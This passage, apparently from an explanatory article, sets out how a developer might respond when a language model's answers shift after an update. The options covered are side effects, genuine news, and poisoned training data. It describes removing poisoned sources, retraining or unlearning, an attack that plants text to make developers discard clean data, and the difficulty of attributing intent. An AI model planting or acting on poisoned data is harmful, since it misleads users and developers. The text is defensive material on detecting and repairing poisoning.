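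If the shift is a side effect, the developer should change the data mix or the training settings and test again. Poison that never names the company would give the same result, so the developer should be slow to settle on this explanation. Leaving out other parts of the batch to find the text that does cause the shift would make the explanation much more convincing.

Genuine new information is a reason to release the update. If the company really won the award, the model's answers should reflect that. But the developer should mark this shift in the records so that it doesn't inflate the estimate of normal variation used to judge later updates.

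If the cause is poison, the developer should hold back the update and remove the whole source, because tracing individual documents will probably miss some. The safest repair is to retrain from a release that predates the source. Other methods make a model forget particular data with less computation. In Li and colleagues' image tests, one worked about as well as full retraining, but two others reduced accuracy because many of the images they had to erase were clean. After the repair, the developer should rerun the test on all 50 topics, since the source may have had other targets. If the source also appears in earlier batches, the reference model may need replacing.

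An attacker could exploit this response by planting text that makes the developer throw away good data. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting how much data the procedure can remove before a person must review the case.

Tracing a shift to a source doesn't prove intent. Retraining can show that three websites changed the model's answers, but not why anyone wrote the reviews. Hundreds of websites may have copied one mistaken press release, and the people who shared the misleading bushfire figures may have believed them. Text hidden from human readers, or the same false sentence on several new websites with one owner, would be better evidence of a deliberate attack. Even then, the company that benefits may not be responsible, because a competitor could plant clumsy praise to get that company into trouble. The developer can leave out false or misleading text without knowing who was responsible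 or why, but should have much stronger evidence before accusing anyone.
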